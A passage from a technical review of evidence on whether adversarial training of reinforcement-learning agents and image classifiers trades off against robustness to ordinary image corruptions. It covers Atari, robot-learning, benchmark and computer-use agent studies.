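| Median blur | 0.979 / 0.167 | 0.635 / 0.071 | 1.000 / 0.035 | 0.946 / 0.144 | 0.589 / 0.201 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.980 / 0.024 | 0.884 / 0.133 | 0.962 / 0.251 | 0.803 / 0.225 | 0.578 / 0.159 |
| Rotation | 0.997 / 0.052 | 0.635 / 0.028 | 0.990 / 0.102 | 0.942 / 0.042 | 0.581 / 0.102 |
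| Shift | 0.985 / 0.049 | 0.865 / 0.065 | 1.000 / 0.246 | 0.935 / 0.095 | 0.623 / 0.117 |
| Perspective change | 0.998 / 0.040 | 0.865 / 0.012 | 0.996 / 0.014 | 0.968 / 0.042 | 0.624 / 0.044 |

In 24 of the 30 comparisons, the corruption had a higher average impact than the attack in the same game, and in 27 it had a smaller perceptual distance. But most of the differences in impact are small. In BankHeist and Pong, the attack already removed nearly the whole score, and in TimePilot the standard errors, 0.15 to 0.27, are larger than any of the differences. The difference is clearest in JamesBond, where the attack left the agent with 285 points and the corruptions left it with 45 to 190.

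Simple corruptions can hurt standard agents about as much as the Carlini-Wagner attack does. Stronger attacks can do more damage, because Carlini-Wagner searches for the smallest change that flips an action, not the change that lowers the score most. Using PA-AD, an attack that takes later steps into account, Sun and colleagues cut a standard RoadRunner agent's score from 46,278 to 0 at a radius of 0.0005, about an eighth of a grey level.

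Korkmaz also concluded that sensitive directions are abundant and do not lie only along the worst case. Whether that is true depends on how the size of a change is measured. When Sun and colleagues tested the same RoadRunner agent with random changes at the same tiny radius, it still scored 44,725, a loss of 3 percent. Most changes of that size are evidently harmless to a standard agent. The corruptions do damage by changing pixel values much more, in ways that LPIPS rates as small.

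Some of the settings also change the image more than Korkmaz's word for them, "imperceptible", suggests. If the software clips pixels to the usual range of 0 to 255, then under the Riverraid setting (a factor of 2.4 and an offset of −275) every pixel below grey level 115 becomes black and every pixel above 220 becomes white. The TimePilot setting is nearly the same. Changes like these can make an object indistinguishable from its background, in which case no agent could have kept its score.

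A few entries are also inconsistent. In TimePilot, rotation produced the lowest raw score, 3,150, yet its impact is lower than that of four corruptions that left the agent with more points. The LPIPS distance and standard error for rotation in TimePilot also match those for rotation in Pong to four decimal places. These look like copying errors and are too small to change the overall result, but they are another reason to want a second set of measurements.

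### The same settings on SA-DDQN and RADIAL

Korkmaz then tested adversarially trained agents in BankHeist and Pong, the two of her five games that also appear in the original SA-DDQN and RADIAL papers. She used the same corruption settings as in her tests on standard agents. The numbers are impacts, so lower is better.

| Corruption | BankHeist: SA-DDQN | BankHeist: RADIAL | BankHeist: standard | Pong: SA-DDQN | Pong: RADIAL | Pong: standard |
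|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.971 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Median blur | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.805 | 0.901 | 1.000 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.962 |
| Rotation | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Shift | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Perspective change | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.996 |

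This table gives no evidence that adversarial training does serious harm. In 24 comparisons with the standard agent, adversarially trained agents lost a larger share of their score in 11, a smaller share in 8 and the same share in 5. The largest gap in favour of standard training was only 0.038, for compression in Pong, where all three agents lost badly. The standard agent scored −19.4 and both adversarially trained agents scored the minimum of −21.

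The table could hardly have shown adversarially trained agents doing much worse than standard agents, because the settings had already made the standard agents collapse. Korkmaz points out that she did not tune the settings to hurt the adversarially trained agents. That is fair to those agents, but it doesn't solve the problem, because a test on which the standard agent loses 98 percent of its score can show that another method helps but can't show much harm.

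Only blur clearly separates the agents, and the blur results contradict the headline claim. In BankHeist, SA-DDQN lost 0.3 percent of its score under a 5×5 median filter, while the standard agent lost 98.3 percent. The filtered frames therefore still contain enough information for nearly normal play, so the standard agent's collapse must come from how its network processes them. The advantage is smaller in Pong. If the agents score 21 on clean frames, the impacts correspond to scores of −12.8 for SA-DDQN, −16.8 for RADIAL and −21 for standard training.

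The BankHeist result does not hold for RADIAL, which lost 98.5 percent under the same filter, so SA-DDQN's robustness there is not a general benefit of adversarial training.

The choice of settings may also make SA-DDQN look somewhat more robust than it is. If Korkmaz picked a filter size because it hurt the standard agent a lot, a different agent could easily suffer less from that size, whatever its training. Testing several filter sizes would show whether the advantage is real, but she didn't publish such a test.

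Averaged over the six corruptions, the impact in Pong is 0.97 for SA-DDQN, 0.98 for RADIAL and 0.99 for standard training. In BankHeist the averages are 0.81, 0.99 and 0.99. From this table alone, adversarial training appears to help against blur and make no difference under the other corruptions.

### The brightness range where the agents part

The evidence for the claimed trade-off is a figure in which Korkmaz varied the strength of four corruptions: compression artefacts, brightness, rotation and contrast. The figure does not include blur, shifts or perspective changes. She concluded from it that adversarially trained agents are less robust than standard ones "across a wide range of parameters".

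She gives figures for only one of the four. For brightness offsets $\beta$ from 3.1 to 20, the adversarially trained agent had an impact close to 1, while the standard agent lost almost nothing. This is the strongest piece of evidence for a trade-off. The offsets in her tables, such as 40 and −275, only make sense on a scale of 0 to 255, so $\beta$ is presumably measured in grey levels. A person would not notice a change at the lower end of the range, and a camera's automatic exposure could easily produce one.

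The figure and the table can both be right. At the BankHeist setting, which raises contrast by a fifth and adds 40 grey levels, SA-DDQN lost a little less than the standard agent. In Pong, with stronger contrast, all three agents failed. A standard agent may therefore keep playing under moderate changes that make an adversarially trained one collapse, while severe changes make both collapse. Differences between agents would then appear only at moderate strengths, which the table omits.

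Neither the caption nor the text names the game or the adversarial training method. An earlier version of the work, *Adversarial Training Blocks Generalization in Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021), varied the same four corruptions and used only one adversarial method, proposed by Zhang and colleagues. Its captions refer to one adversarially trained model and one standard model, with scores averaged over 10 episodes. The later figure therefore probably shows SA-DDQN too. Neither the 2021 paper nor Korkmaz's second workshop version from later that year names the game.

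An older result makes it less likely that the figure shows Pong. An attacker with a radius of 3/255 can add 3 grey levels to every pixel, yet SA-DDQN still scored a perfect 21 in Pong when Oikarinen and colleagues attacked it at that radius. If a uniform change of 3.1 grey levels makes an SA-DDQN agent collapse in Pong, either they missed a very simple attack or the collapse begins just above 3 grey levels. Korkmaz's agent may also have been less robust than theirs, or the figure may show BankHeist or some other game. Their SA-DDQN agent did collapse at 5/255, so a collapse in the rest of the brightness range would not be surprising in the same way.

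The collapse doesn't contradict any certificate, because an offset of 3.1 is about three times the training radius in the original SA-DDQN and RADIAL papers. But that doesn't explain why the standard agent coped with an offset of 20, even though it has no guarantee and a one-level attack can ruin it. Korkmaz's explanation is that training against changes with fine spatial detail weakens an agent against other kinds of changes.

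In the 2021 paper, Korkmaz also predicted that adversarially trained agents would struggle to learn reasonable policies in ProcGen, because its randomly generated levels force an agent to generalise. However, the RADIAL agents of Oikarinen and colleagues matched standard agents on the full range of levels in two of three games. This is evidence against the broader claim in Korkmaz's title that adversarial training blocks generalisation. It doesn't contradict the brightness result, because a new level is a different kind of change from a brighter image.

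### What else could explain the gap?

Korkmaz's standard and adversarially trained agents may have differed in more than their training method. Sun and colleagues note that the released SA-DDQN and RADIAL agents see a single frame, while most Atari agents see a stack of four. Korkmaz does not say how many frames any of her agents saw, or whether she used released agents or trained her own. If the standard agent saw four frames and the adversarially trained one saw a single frame, that could account for part of the difference in their results.

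Her tables contain a hint that her standard BankHeist agent was not the same as the one in earlier papers. They list no clean scores, but if the minimum score is 0, impact and raw score together imply one:

$$\text{score}_{\text{clean}} = \frac{\text{score}_{\text{changed}}}{1-\mathcal I}.$$

Blur left the standard agent with 18 points and an impact of 0.979, which implies an unperturbed score of about 857. The entries for the attack, the shift and the compression artefacts imply between 833 and 867, but the one for brightness and contrast implies 500, another entry that doesn't fit. The standard DQN that Oikarinen and colleagues trained scored 1,325 in this game, so Korkmaz's standard agent played noticeably worse and probably came from a different training set-up. If her SA-DDQN and RADIAL agents were the released ones, they differed from her standard agent in more than adversarial training,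 but the comparison could still be fair if she trained all three herself.

It is also unclear whether the 2021 and 2023 agents used the same network design. For her standard agents in 2021, Korkmaz cited the paper on duelling networks, which estimate the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action. In 2023 she cited the paper on double Q-learning, which can be used with or without a duelling network. The two designs might well react differently to a brighter image.

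The 10 runs probably don't capture how much retrained agents differ. The 2023 paper calls them independent runs and the 2021 version calls them episodes, so they are most likely 10 games played by one trained network. If so, the standard errors measure only chance variation between games, not whether a second SA-DDQN agent, trained from a different random start, would also fail at an offset of 3.1. A gap as wide as the one in the brightness test is unlikely to come from chance variation between games, but it could more plausibly come from a quirk of the one network.

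Korkmaz also didn't vary the training radius. If adversarial training causes the weakness, agents trained with a larger radius should presumably collapse at smaller brightness changes, or at least not at larger ones. Comparing several agents that differ only in their radius would test this directly and remove the doubts about frames and network design. A larger radius could equally well help, because a brightness change of 3 grey levels lies inside a radius of 3/255. Sun and colleagues report Atari agents that hold up better against strong attacks of that size, so training with a larger radius is feasible.

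Impact is relative to each agent's own clean score, but modest differences in clean scores cannot reverse the order here, because one agent keeps nearly all of its score and the other loses nearly all of it. These differences would matter more for the other three corruptions in the figure if the gaps there are narrower.

The comparison between training methods also covers only BankHeist, Pong and whichever game the figure shows. BankHeist and Pong have simple graphics with large flat areas, so they are probably unrepresentative of camera images. The published comparison includes only Q-learning agents, and Korkmaz refers readers to a fuller version of the paper for results on agents that learn action probabilities directly.

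### Measuring which pixels matter

In *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Korkmaz (2024) returned to SA-DDQN and examined which pixels an agent's decisions are most sensitive to, and how that changes over time and under different disturbances. She did not record how adversarially trained agents score under corruptions.

The method has three steps:

1. For each state $s_i$, compute the gradient $g_i$ of a loss that rises as the agent becomes less likely to take its preferred action. The gradient is itself an image, with large values at the pixels where a tiny change would do most to unsettle the decision.
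2. Collect these gradients over 10 episodes and combine them into a matrix, $\mathcal L(S) = \frac1n \sum_i g_i g_i^\top$.
3. Take the eigenvector $\mathcal G_S$ of that matrix with the largest eigenvalue. This is the single direction that overlaps most with the gradients across all the states in $S$.

To compare clean frames $S$ with altered frames $S'$, she uses what she calls the feature correlation quotient. If $E(z) = \frac1n \sum_i (z^\top g_i)^2$ is the average squared overlap between a direction $z$ and the gradients from the clean frames, the quotient is

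$$\Lambda(S',S) = \frac{E(\mathcal G_{S'})}{E(\mathcal G_S)}.$$

The quotient lies between 0 and 1. Suppose an image has two pixels, and on clean frames the average squared gradient is 4 at the left pixel and 1 at the right one, with no correlation between them. The main direction $\mathcal G_S$ then points to the left pixel. The quotient is 1/4 if blur moves the main direction to the right pixel, and 1 if the left pixel stays the most sensitive.

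Games contain some randomness, so even a second run on clean frames gives less than 1. In Pong, a clean rerun and compression artefacts both gave 0.49, perspective changes 0.43, brightness and contrast 0.17, rotation 0.14 and blur 0.08. In BankHeist, a clean rerun gave 0.84 and blur 0.10. Korkmaz does not split these results by training method, so we cannot tell from them whether SA-DDQN handles corruptions better or worse.

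The quotient is also a poor predictor of lost points. Compression in Pong changed the sensitive direction no more than an ordinary rerun did, yet in the 2023 tests a standard Pong agent lost 96 percent of its score under compression. The compression settings may differ between the two papers, but a corruption can evidently lower an agent's score sharply without changing which pixels the agent is most sensitive to.

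Korkmaz reports that SA-DDQN agents are sensitive to pixels in different parts of the image than agents with standard training, and that these pixels form tighter, separate clusters. In RoadRunner and Freeway, the size of the SA-DDQN agents' gradient also varies much more from one frame to the next, and she concludes that adversarial training causes larger jumps in sensitivity.

The spikes are only indirect evidence about brightness or blur. A gradient describes how the network responds to an extremely small change, while the brightness test moved every pixel by 3 to 20 grey levels. The plots also show standardised gradients, so they seem to compare how uneven each agent's sensitivity is, not how high it is overall. An agent that is highly sensitive on only a few frames could still be the more robust of the two, depending on whether a wrong move on those frames loses points.

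### Restatements and the lack of a replication

Korkmaz's NeurIPS 2024 workshop paper, *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that adversarially trained agents are neither robust nor safe and that standard agents generalise better. It also appears under the title *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Is Neither Robust nor Safe*. Korkmaz states that the paper reiterates results from her earlier publications. Its figure on corruptions has the same caption as the 2023 figure, so it adds no new evidence about brightness or compression.

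The workshop paper does repeat one older experiment relevant to ordinary noise, in which Korkmaz applied perturbations computed on a standard agent to SA-DDQN agents and compared them with Gaussian noise. The perturbations had an impact of 1.0 in Pong, 0.758 in BankHeist and 0.397 in RoadRunner. Perturbations computed on a standard agent in a different game had impacts of 0.659, 0.241 and 0.546, respectively, while Gaussian noise had impacts of only 0.019, 0.061 and 0.023.

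SA-DDQN thus coped well with random noise, which is also an ordinary corruption. The table doesn't include a standard agent for comparison or give the strength of the noise, so it cannot show that adversarial training helped. But SA-DDQN agents can clearly withstand at least one kind of change that isn't tailored to the agent.

Two papers by other researchers retested SA-DDQN and RADIAL under attack, but their main Atari comparisons leave out blur, compression and brightness changes. The paper that introduced WocaR, *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022), tested both under several attacks and found them robust to projected gradient descent but still vulnerable to PA-AD. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) reported clean scores, scores under two attacks and certification rates. Small attacks barely changed the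 scores in its BankHeist tests, where SA-DDQN scored 1,236 on clean frames and 1,232 under attack, and RADIAL scored 1,342 both times.

No independent replication or rebuttal of Korkmaz's comparison seems to exist, although a small one could have escaped notice. Repeating the comparison would not take much compute, because the SA-DDQN and RADIAL agents are public and a brightness test only requires running more games on altered frames, without computing attacks. Most of the compute would go into training matched standard agents, with the same network and number of training frames, from several random seeds.

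## What do robots, control tasks and newer agents show?

Outside Atari, a driving simulation comes closest to testing the claimed trade-off. No adversarially trained network in it coped with autumn and night conditions, which fits Korkmaz's conclusion, although these networks learned by copying a human driver, not by reinforcement learning. Most other studies use disturbances other than image corruptions, such as a heavier body or a missing sensor, and adversarial training clearly helped in some of them.

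### A robot that follows its operator

In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) worked with a four-wheeled robot that follows a person at a distance of about a metre. The operator turns this behaviour on and off with gestures. One neural network classifies the camera images as "enable", "disable" or "idle", and a second uses 541 distances from a laser scanner (LiDAR) to choose one of seven movements. Both were trained by supervised learning on labelled examples.

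The camera network was a ResNet50, a common image classifier, pretrained on a large collection of photographs. The team fine-tuned its last few layers on 1,825 gesture images, using fast gradient attacks with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0 (standard training), 1 or 2 grey levels. They then ran the robot through seven scenarios, three of which involved direct sunlight or artificial lighting, and counted the misread gestures that wrongly switched it on or off.

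| Training radius | Accuracy on attacked training images | Accuracy on clean validation images | Misread gestures, all scenarios | Misread gestures, lighting scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.7% | 98.4% | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 52.0% | 92.8% | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 32.5% | 71.9% | 18 | 5 |

Lighting is the only ordinary image change in this experiment, and it doesn't seem to explain the errors. The network with radius 2 made 5 errors in the three lighting scenarios and 13 in the other four. It recognized gestures poorly in every scenario, as expected from its clean accuracy of 72 percent.

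Adversarial training had also largely failed at that radius. The network classified 32.5 percent of the attacked training images correctly, about what guessing among three classes would achieve. This may be because only the last few layers were fine-tuned, so the earlier layers could not learn features that resist the attack. The 18 errors are therefore weak evidence about networks that adversarial training has made robust.

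Lechner and colleagues sort a controller's errors by where they occur. A *transient* error occurs on a single input when the network gets all the nearby inputs right. A *conditional* error affects a region of inputs, and a *systematic* error affects all inputs. They call the gesture errors transient because these were spread across the scenarios, which fits the definition only loosely.

The LiDAR network made conditional errors. Its training replaced the small ball around each example with "safety domains", which are sets of scans $D_i$ for which the network must give an answer $z_i$:

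$$\min_\theta \Big[\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \mathcal L\big(y_i, f_\theta(x_i)\big) + \lambda\, \frac1k \sum_{i=1}^k \max_{\tilde x \in D_i} \mathcal L\big(z_i, f_\theta(\tilde x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary training error, the second is the worst error within each domain, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. At safety level 1, the robot must not drive forward if three neighbouring rays measure 20 cm or less. At level 2, one such ray is enough, and level 3 extends the rule to a wider range of readings on the other rays. The team used interval bounds to guarantee that the trained networks satisfy these rules.

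With standard training, the robot completed all seven navigation scenarios. It completed five at level 1, four at level 2 and none at level 3. But an attacker could make the standard network drive the robot forward when a large object was 10 cm ahead. The level 1 and level 2 networks failed only while driving forward, for example in a narrow hallway. This is probably because a scan taken in a narrow hallway looks a lot like one in which the rule forbids driving forward.

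The result concerns ordinary performance on uncorrupted LiDAR scans, not camera images. Lechner and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a network's expected error is at least as high outside the safety domains as inside them. The theorem compares two regions for the same network, so it doesn't prove that a network with safety-domain training does worse outside the domains than a standard network would.

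### Larger networks, and driving in autumn and at night

In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) tested 456 models to find out whether newer techniques had resolved the tradeoff between robustness and accuracy. They tried larger networks, smoother activation functions and stronger weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small. They also tried vision transformers (ViTs), which process an image as a sequence of patches, and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which disturbs both the network's weights and its inputs during training.

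For the gesture task, they now trained all layers, repeated each run with five random seeds, and collected 459 new images under conditions like those on the robot. The table shows some of the results. The attack has a radius of 8 grey levels and uses the validation images. The last column shows results on the new images without an attack.

| Network | Training | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on new images |
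|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Standard | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| ResNet50 | Radius 2 | 55.3% | 76.0% |
| ResNet101 | Radius 8 | 43.9% | 41.7% |
| ViT-Small | Standard | 0.8% | 94.1% |
| ViT-Large | Standard | 20.8% | 85.9% |
| ViT-Large | Radius 2 | 67.1% | 89.6% |
| ViT-Large | Radius 8 | 58.0% | 47.2% |
| ViT-Large | Radius 8 with AWP | 89.7% | 88.9% |

Lechner and colleagues conclude that the harm to accuracy still outweighs the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude. The last row seems inconsistent with that conclusion. Compared with the most accurate standard network, ViT-Large with AWP is 5 percentage points less accurate on new images but 89 points more accurate under attack. It is even slightly more accurate on new images than ViT-Large with standard training. The 5-point loss could still matter on a real robot, since the team's rule of thumb is that the gesture network needs a validation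 accuracy above 90 percent.

Network size seems to be part of the explanation. Lechner and colleagues cite a theoretical result that a network needs at least about $nd$ parameters to fit a smooth function to $n$ examples of $d$ numbers each. The training set has about 1,826 colour images of 256×256 pixels, so $nd$ is roughly 360 million. ViT-Large, with 304 million parameters, is much closer to that than ResNet50, with 24 million.

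Some networks failed completely. ResNet101 with radius 8 scored 41.7 percent on the new images, almost exactly the share that show the idle gesture, so it probably labelled nearly everything idle. If so, its 43.9 percent under attack is not evidence of robustness, because an attack can't change the output of a network that gives the same label whatever the input.

Results on the LiDAR task improved much less. Making the network up to 16 times larger added a few percentage points at most, and no network with a safety guarantee reached the 80 percent validation accuracy that the team considers necessary. The best of these reached 78.7 percent, compared with 85.7 percent for the best standard network.

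The driving task comes closest to testing ordinary image changes. The network takes a 160×48 colour image from a camera on the car and predicts the curvature of the road. The team trained networks with every radius from 0 to 8 grey levels, using recordings of a human driving in summer and winter. They then let the networks steer in a simulator, with 100 runs in each of four conditions (summer, winter, autumn and night), and counted how often the car left the road.

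Most of the standard networks drove all 200 summer and winter runs without a crash. No network trained adversarially at the larger radii drove safely even in these familiar conditions. Adversarial training made every type of network worse in the unfamiliar conditions, especially autumn, and no adversarially trained network drove safely in them.

Part of this is worse driving in general, since a car that leaves the road in summer will probably leave it in autumn too. But at small radii, some adversarially trained networks apparently still drove well in summer and winter but failed in autumn and at night. This suggests that they are also less robust to changed conditions. The size of this effect is uncertain because Lechner and colleagues plot the crash counts without listing the numbers.

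Darkness is an ordinary image change, while autumn also changes the scene itself. Both differ somewhat from the brightness test in which the performance of Korkmaz's adversarially trained agent collapsed. The team in the driving study rescaled every image to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, which cancels any uniform change in brightness or contrast as long as no pixel is clipped. Adding 10 grey levels to every pixel would therefore not have affected these networks. Their failure at night must have had another cause, perhaps uneven light, camera noise or the loss of detail in dark areas.

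### Pushes, new levels and missing sensors

An adversary can also act on a robot's body and leave its observations alone. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots against a second agent that pushes them. It can apply a force to the foot of the one-legged Hopper, for instance, or to both feet of a two-legged walker. The robot and its adversary play a zero-sum game:

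$$\max_{\mu} \min_{\nu}\ \mathbb E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t, b_t)\Big], \qquad a_t \sim \mu(\cdot \mid s_t),\ b_t \sim \nu(\cdot \mid s_t).$$

The robot's policy $\mu$ chooses its action $a_t$, and the adversary's policy $\nu$ chooses the push $b_t$. Training alternates between the two policies, updating one while the other stays fixed. Researchers have to set the strength of the pushes carefully, because an adversary that is too strong can always stop the robot and leave it nothing to learn from.

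The team trained 50 policies per task from different random starts and compared them with policies trained by the same algorithm without an adversary. In four of the five tasks, the adversarially trained policies earned more reward on average even when no adversary was pushing the robot, and they tied in the fifth, balancing a pendulum. They also did better when the team changed the robot's mass or the ground's friction, and under most combinations of the two.

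These robots observe 4 to 17 numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, so no image corruption is involved. Still, mass and friction do not depend on the agent, and training against an adversary helped the robots handle changes in both, probably because the adversary's moves resemble those changes. Higher friction acts on a foot much like an extra force against its motion, so the robot has in effect already practised it. An agent trained against pixel changes of one grey level has had no comparable practice with a frame 10 levels brighter.

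However, the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of a *worst-case* adversary, because the other robots trained without any pushes. Random pushes might have produced much of the same gain.

The ProcGen games do use images, and RADIAL's protection carried over to levels the agents had never seen. Oikarinen and colleagues trained their agents on 200 levels, then attacked them on the full range of levels using projected gradient descent with a radius of 5/255. In Fruitbot, the attack reduced the standard agent's score from 26.1 to 8.5, but the RADIAL agent's only from 26.1 to 25.8. In CoinRun, the standard agent's score fell from 6.7 to 3.4, while the RADIAL agent's stayed at 6.7.

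In Jumper, the RADIAL agent lost 0.3 points under the same attack, while the standard agent lost 1.1. The ProcGen tests changed images only through attacks, so they don't show how the agents handle blur or compression.

Can training on random disturbances replace training on the worst ones? Stahlhofen, Hermes and colleagues (2026), in *ADMISSABLE*, studied this with simulated robots that lose one number from their observations for a whole episode, as if a sensor had failed. The missing number becomes zero, and the agent receives a signal telling it which one is gone. One group of agents trained with a randomly chosen gap in each episode. For the other group, gaps that did more damage came up more often, with probability

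$$p(i) = \frac{1/(R_i - l + \epsilon)}{\sum_j 1/(R_j - l + \epsilon)}.$$

Here $R_i$ is the return the agent earns without number $i$, $l$ is a lower bound on the returns, which the team set to 0, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A gap that leaves the agent with a return of 500 is therefore twice as likely as one that leaves it with 1,000. The training updates these probabilities every 5,000 steps.

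The team scored each agent by its return under the single worst gap, averaged over five training runs. Training on the more harmful gaps gave better results than training on random gaps for all three robots. The advantage was larger for robots with more observations, which ranged from 11 for Hopper to 105 for the four-legged Ant. Stahlhofen and colleagues call the performance of the Ant agents trained on random gaps "catastrophic". Random training removes any particular one of Ant's 105 observations in only about 1 percent of episodes, so these agents had little practice without the one they needed most.

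The study tests missing sensor readings, not image corruptions. It also can't show whether the extra protection lowers returns elsewhere, because it reports neither the average return over all gaps nor the return with complete observations. The average would have been easy to add, since the training method already estimates the return for every gap. The study is evidence that an agent can be robust to random disturbances and still have a severe weakness. This is the reverse of Korkmaz's claim, but both can be true.

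### Two benchmarks

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing many methods under the same conditions, which should make a trade-off easier to find. It has more than sixty tasks, mostly in robot control, with disturbances to the agent's observations, its actions or the environment itself. One test added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to a simulated running robot's observations, which were joint angles and speeds, not images. The scores of standard PPO agents fell quickly as the noise grew, and fell further when the agents had trained without the noise.

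One comparison that includes adversarial training uses two tasks for a simulated robot arm, opening a door and lifting an object. The door's distance changes together with the height of its handle, and the object's position changes together with its colour. ATLA, which trains an agent and an attacker in turn, had a less steady reward than RSC, which generates additional training data as it learns.

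This result is weak evidence against adversarial training. The comparison had no standard agent, so we can't tell whether ATLA's attacker made the agent worse or just failed to help. ATLA also prepares an agent for false observations, while here the scene itself changed.

The second benchmark, *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), tested DQN, PPO and SAC agents (SAC is another standard learning algorithm) in a moon-landing game and a motorway driving task. It combined the agents with several attacks and defences, for 192 configurations in all. The score is the agent's average return over attack radii from 0 to 0.05, divided by its return without an attack or a defence. A score of 1 means no loss, and a negative score means that the average return was negative.

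| Agent and task | Attack | No defence | Average of last 3 observations | Rounding to 16 levels | Outlier clipping | Attack detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, moon landing | Fast gradient | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.547 | −0.453 | −2.018 |
| SAC, moon landing | Projected gradient | 0.590 | 0.752 | 0.346 | −0.846 | −0.634 |
| SAC, motorway | Fast gradient | 1.002 | 0.541 | 0.987 | 0.318 | 0.153 |

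Several defences did far more harm than the attacks. The SAC agent on the motorway lost none of its score under attack, but lost 85 percent with a detector added. The detector replaces any suspicious observation with the last one it judged clean, so the agent was probably acting on outdated information. Averaging, which Mohan and colleagues describe as consistently strong, helped both moon-landing agents in the table but lowered the motorway agent's score by almost half.

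These defences are filters that alter each observation before it reaches an agent with standard training. None of them is adversarial training, which the authors leave to future work. The observations are lists of 8 or 25 numbers, and rounding these may do more harm than rounding an image's pixels. The benchmark is a good reason to also test every defence without an attacker, but it isn't evidence about SA-DDQN or RADIAL.

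### Agents that use a computer

Computer-use agents operate ordinary software using large models that handle both text and images. They look at screenshots and choose where to click and what to type. *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) added nine everyday disruptions to each of the 369 desktop tasks in an existing benchmark, OSWorld, producing 3,321 disrupted tasks. Some disruptions change what the agent sees, such as pop-ups, subtitles or a different screen resolution. Others interfere with its work, such as an accidental click, a lost network connection or a demand to log in.

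The paper contrasts robustness to these disruptions with "adversarial robustness", but it uses that term for how an agent responds to high-risk tasks, such as illegal acts or privacy violations, not to computed pixel changes. Completing a high-risk task is a safety failure, whereas an agent in the Atari studies does well if it completes its task despite an adversary.

UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the strongest existing agent in the test, completed 24.2 percent of the tasks without disruptions. The reported average of 18.7 percent includes these undisrupted tasks, and over the nine disruptions alone the average is 18.1 percent. Its results under the visual disruptions varied widely:

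| Disruption | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 24.2% |
| Marks on the screen | 23.3% |
| Subtitles | 22.8% |
| Overlapping windows | 19.3% |
| Changed resolution | 11.7% |
| Pop-ups | 10.3% |

Marks, subtitles and a changed resolution are the closest to ordinary image corruptions. Marks and subtitles did little harm, but the changed resolution halved the success rate. In the examples that Sun, Zhu and colleagues examined, the agent clicked beside its target. A pop-up is more than a visual change, because the agent may have to close it. The login demand cut the success rate to 10.5 percent. It can require a password the agent doesn't have, in which case visual robustness wouldn't help.

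The general-purpose models in the test, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are several generations old and completed at most 11 percent of the tasks even without disruptions, so their results are weak evidence about current agents. None of the agents received adversarial training against pixel changes, so the test could not have revealed a trade-off. The study's own agent, which trained in disrupted environments, completed 27.8 percent of the undisrupted tasks and 22.3 percent of the disrupted ones. These scores may be partly due to familiarity with the benchmark, since the agent trained on 128 of its tasks.

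## What do image classifiers show about the same trade-off?

Researchers have studied this trade-off more closely in image classifiers than in agents. Adversarial training usually makes classifiers better at recognising noisy and compressed pictures and many blurred ones, but worse at recognising pictures with fog or low contrast. Whether it helps on average depends largely on the perturbation radius.

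Most of the results below use CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, or ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C are their test images with Hendrycks and Dietterich's common corruptions applied.

### Errors in noise and errors under attack

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argued that the two kinds of robustness are closely linked. They start with a linear classifier, for which a flat boundary separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in an image, and the classifier gets a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies wrong. The $\ell_2$ distance from the clean image to the nearest error is then

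$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1 percent, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is −2.33 and $d$ is 0.23. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a typical noisy copy lies $0.1 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 5.5$ away. If one in a hundred random changes of that length causes an error, an attacker can cause one with a change 24 times smaller.

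Neural networks are not linear, but for most test images the nearest error Ford and colleagues could find was about as far away as this formula predicts. They also cite a theorem that holds for any classifier: at least half of the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. A classifier therefore can't resist attacks on noisy images unless it makes few errors in noise. The theorem doesn't cover attacks on clean images, which adversarial training usually targets, so the evidence for the link in that case comes from experiments.

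In one of those experiments, Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that later attacks had broken, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. This suggests that measuring accuracy in Gaussian noise is a quick way to check new defences.

### Noise and compression improve, fog and contrast get worse

Ford and colleagues tested the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues released on ordinary corruptions. That network was trained against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of up to 8 grey levels. They compared it with a standard network and with one trained on images with Gaussian noise. The table gives accuracy on some of the corruptions, averaged over five severity levels.

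| Corruption | Standard training | Adversarial training | Training with random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Gaussian blur | 75.3% | 82.1% | 74.2% |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% | 71.6% |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| Brightness | 94.0% | 87.1% | 91.8% |
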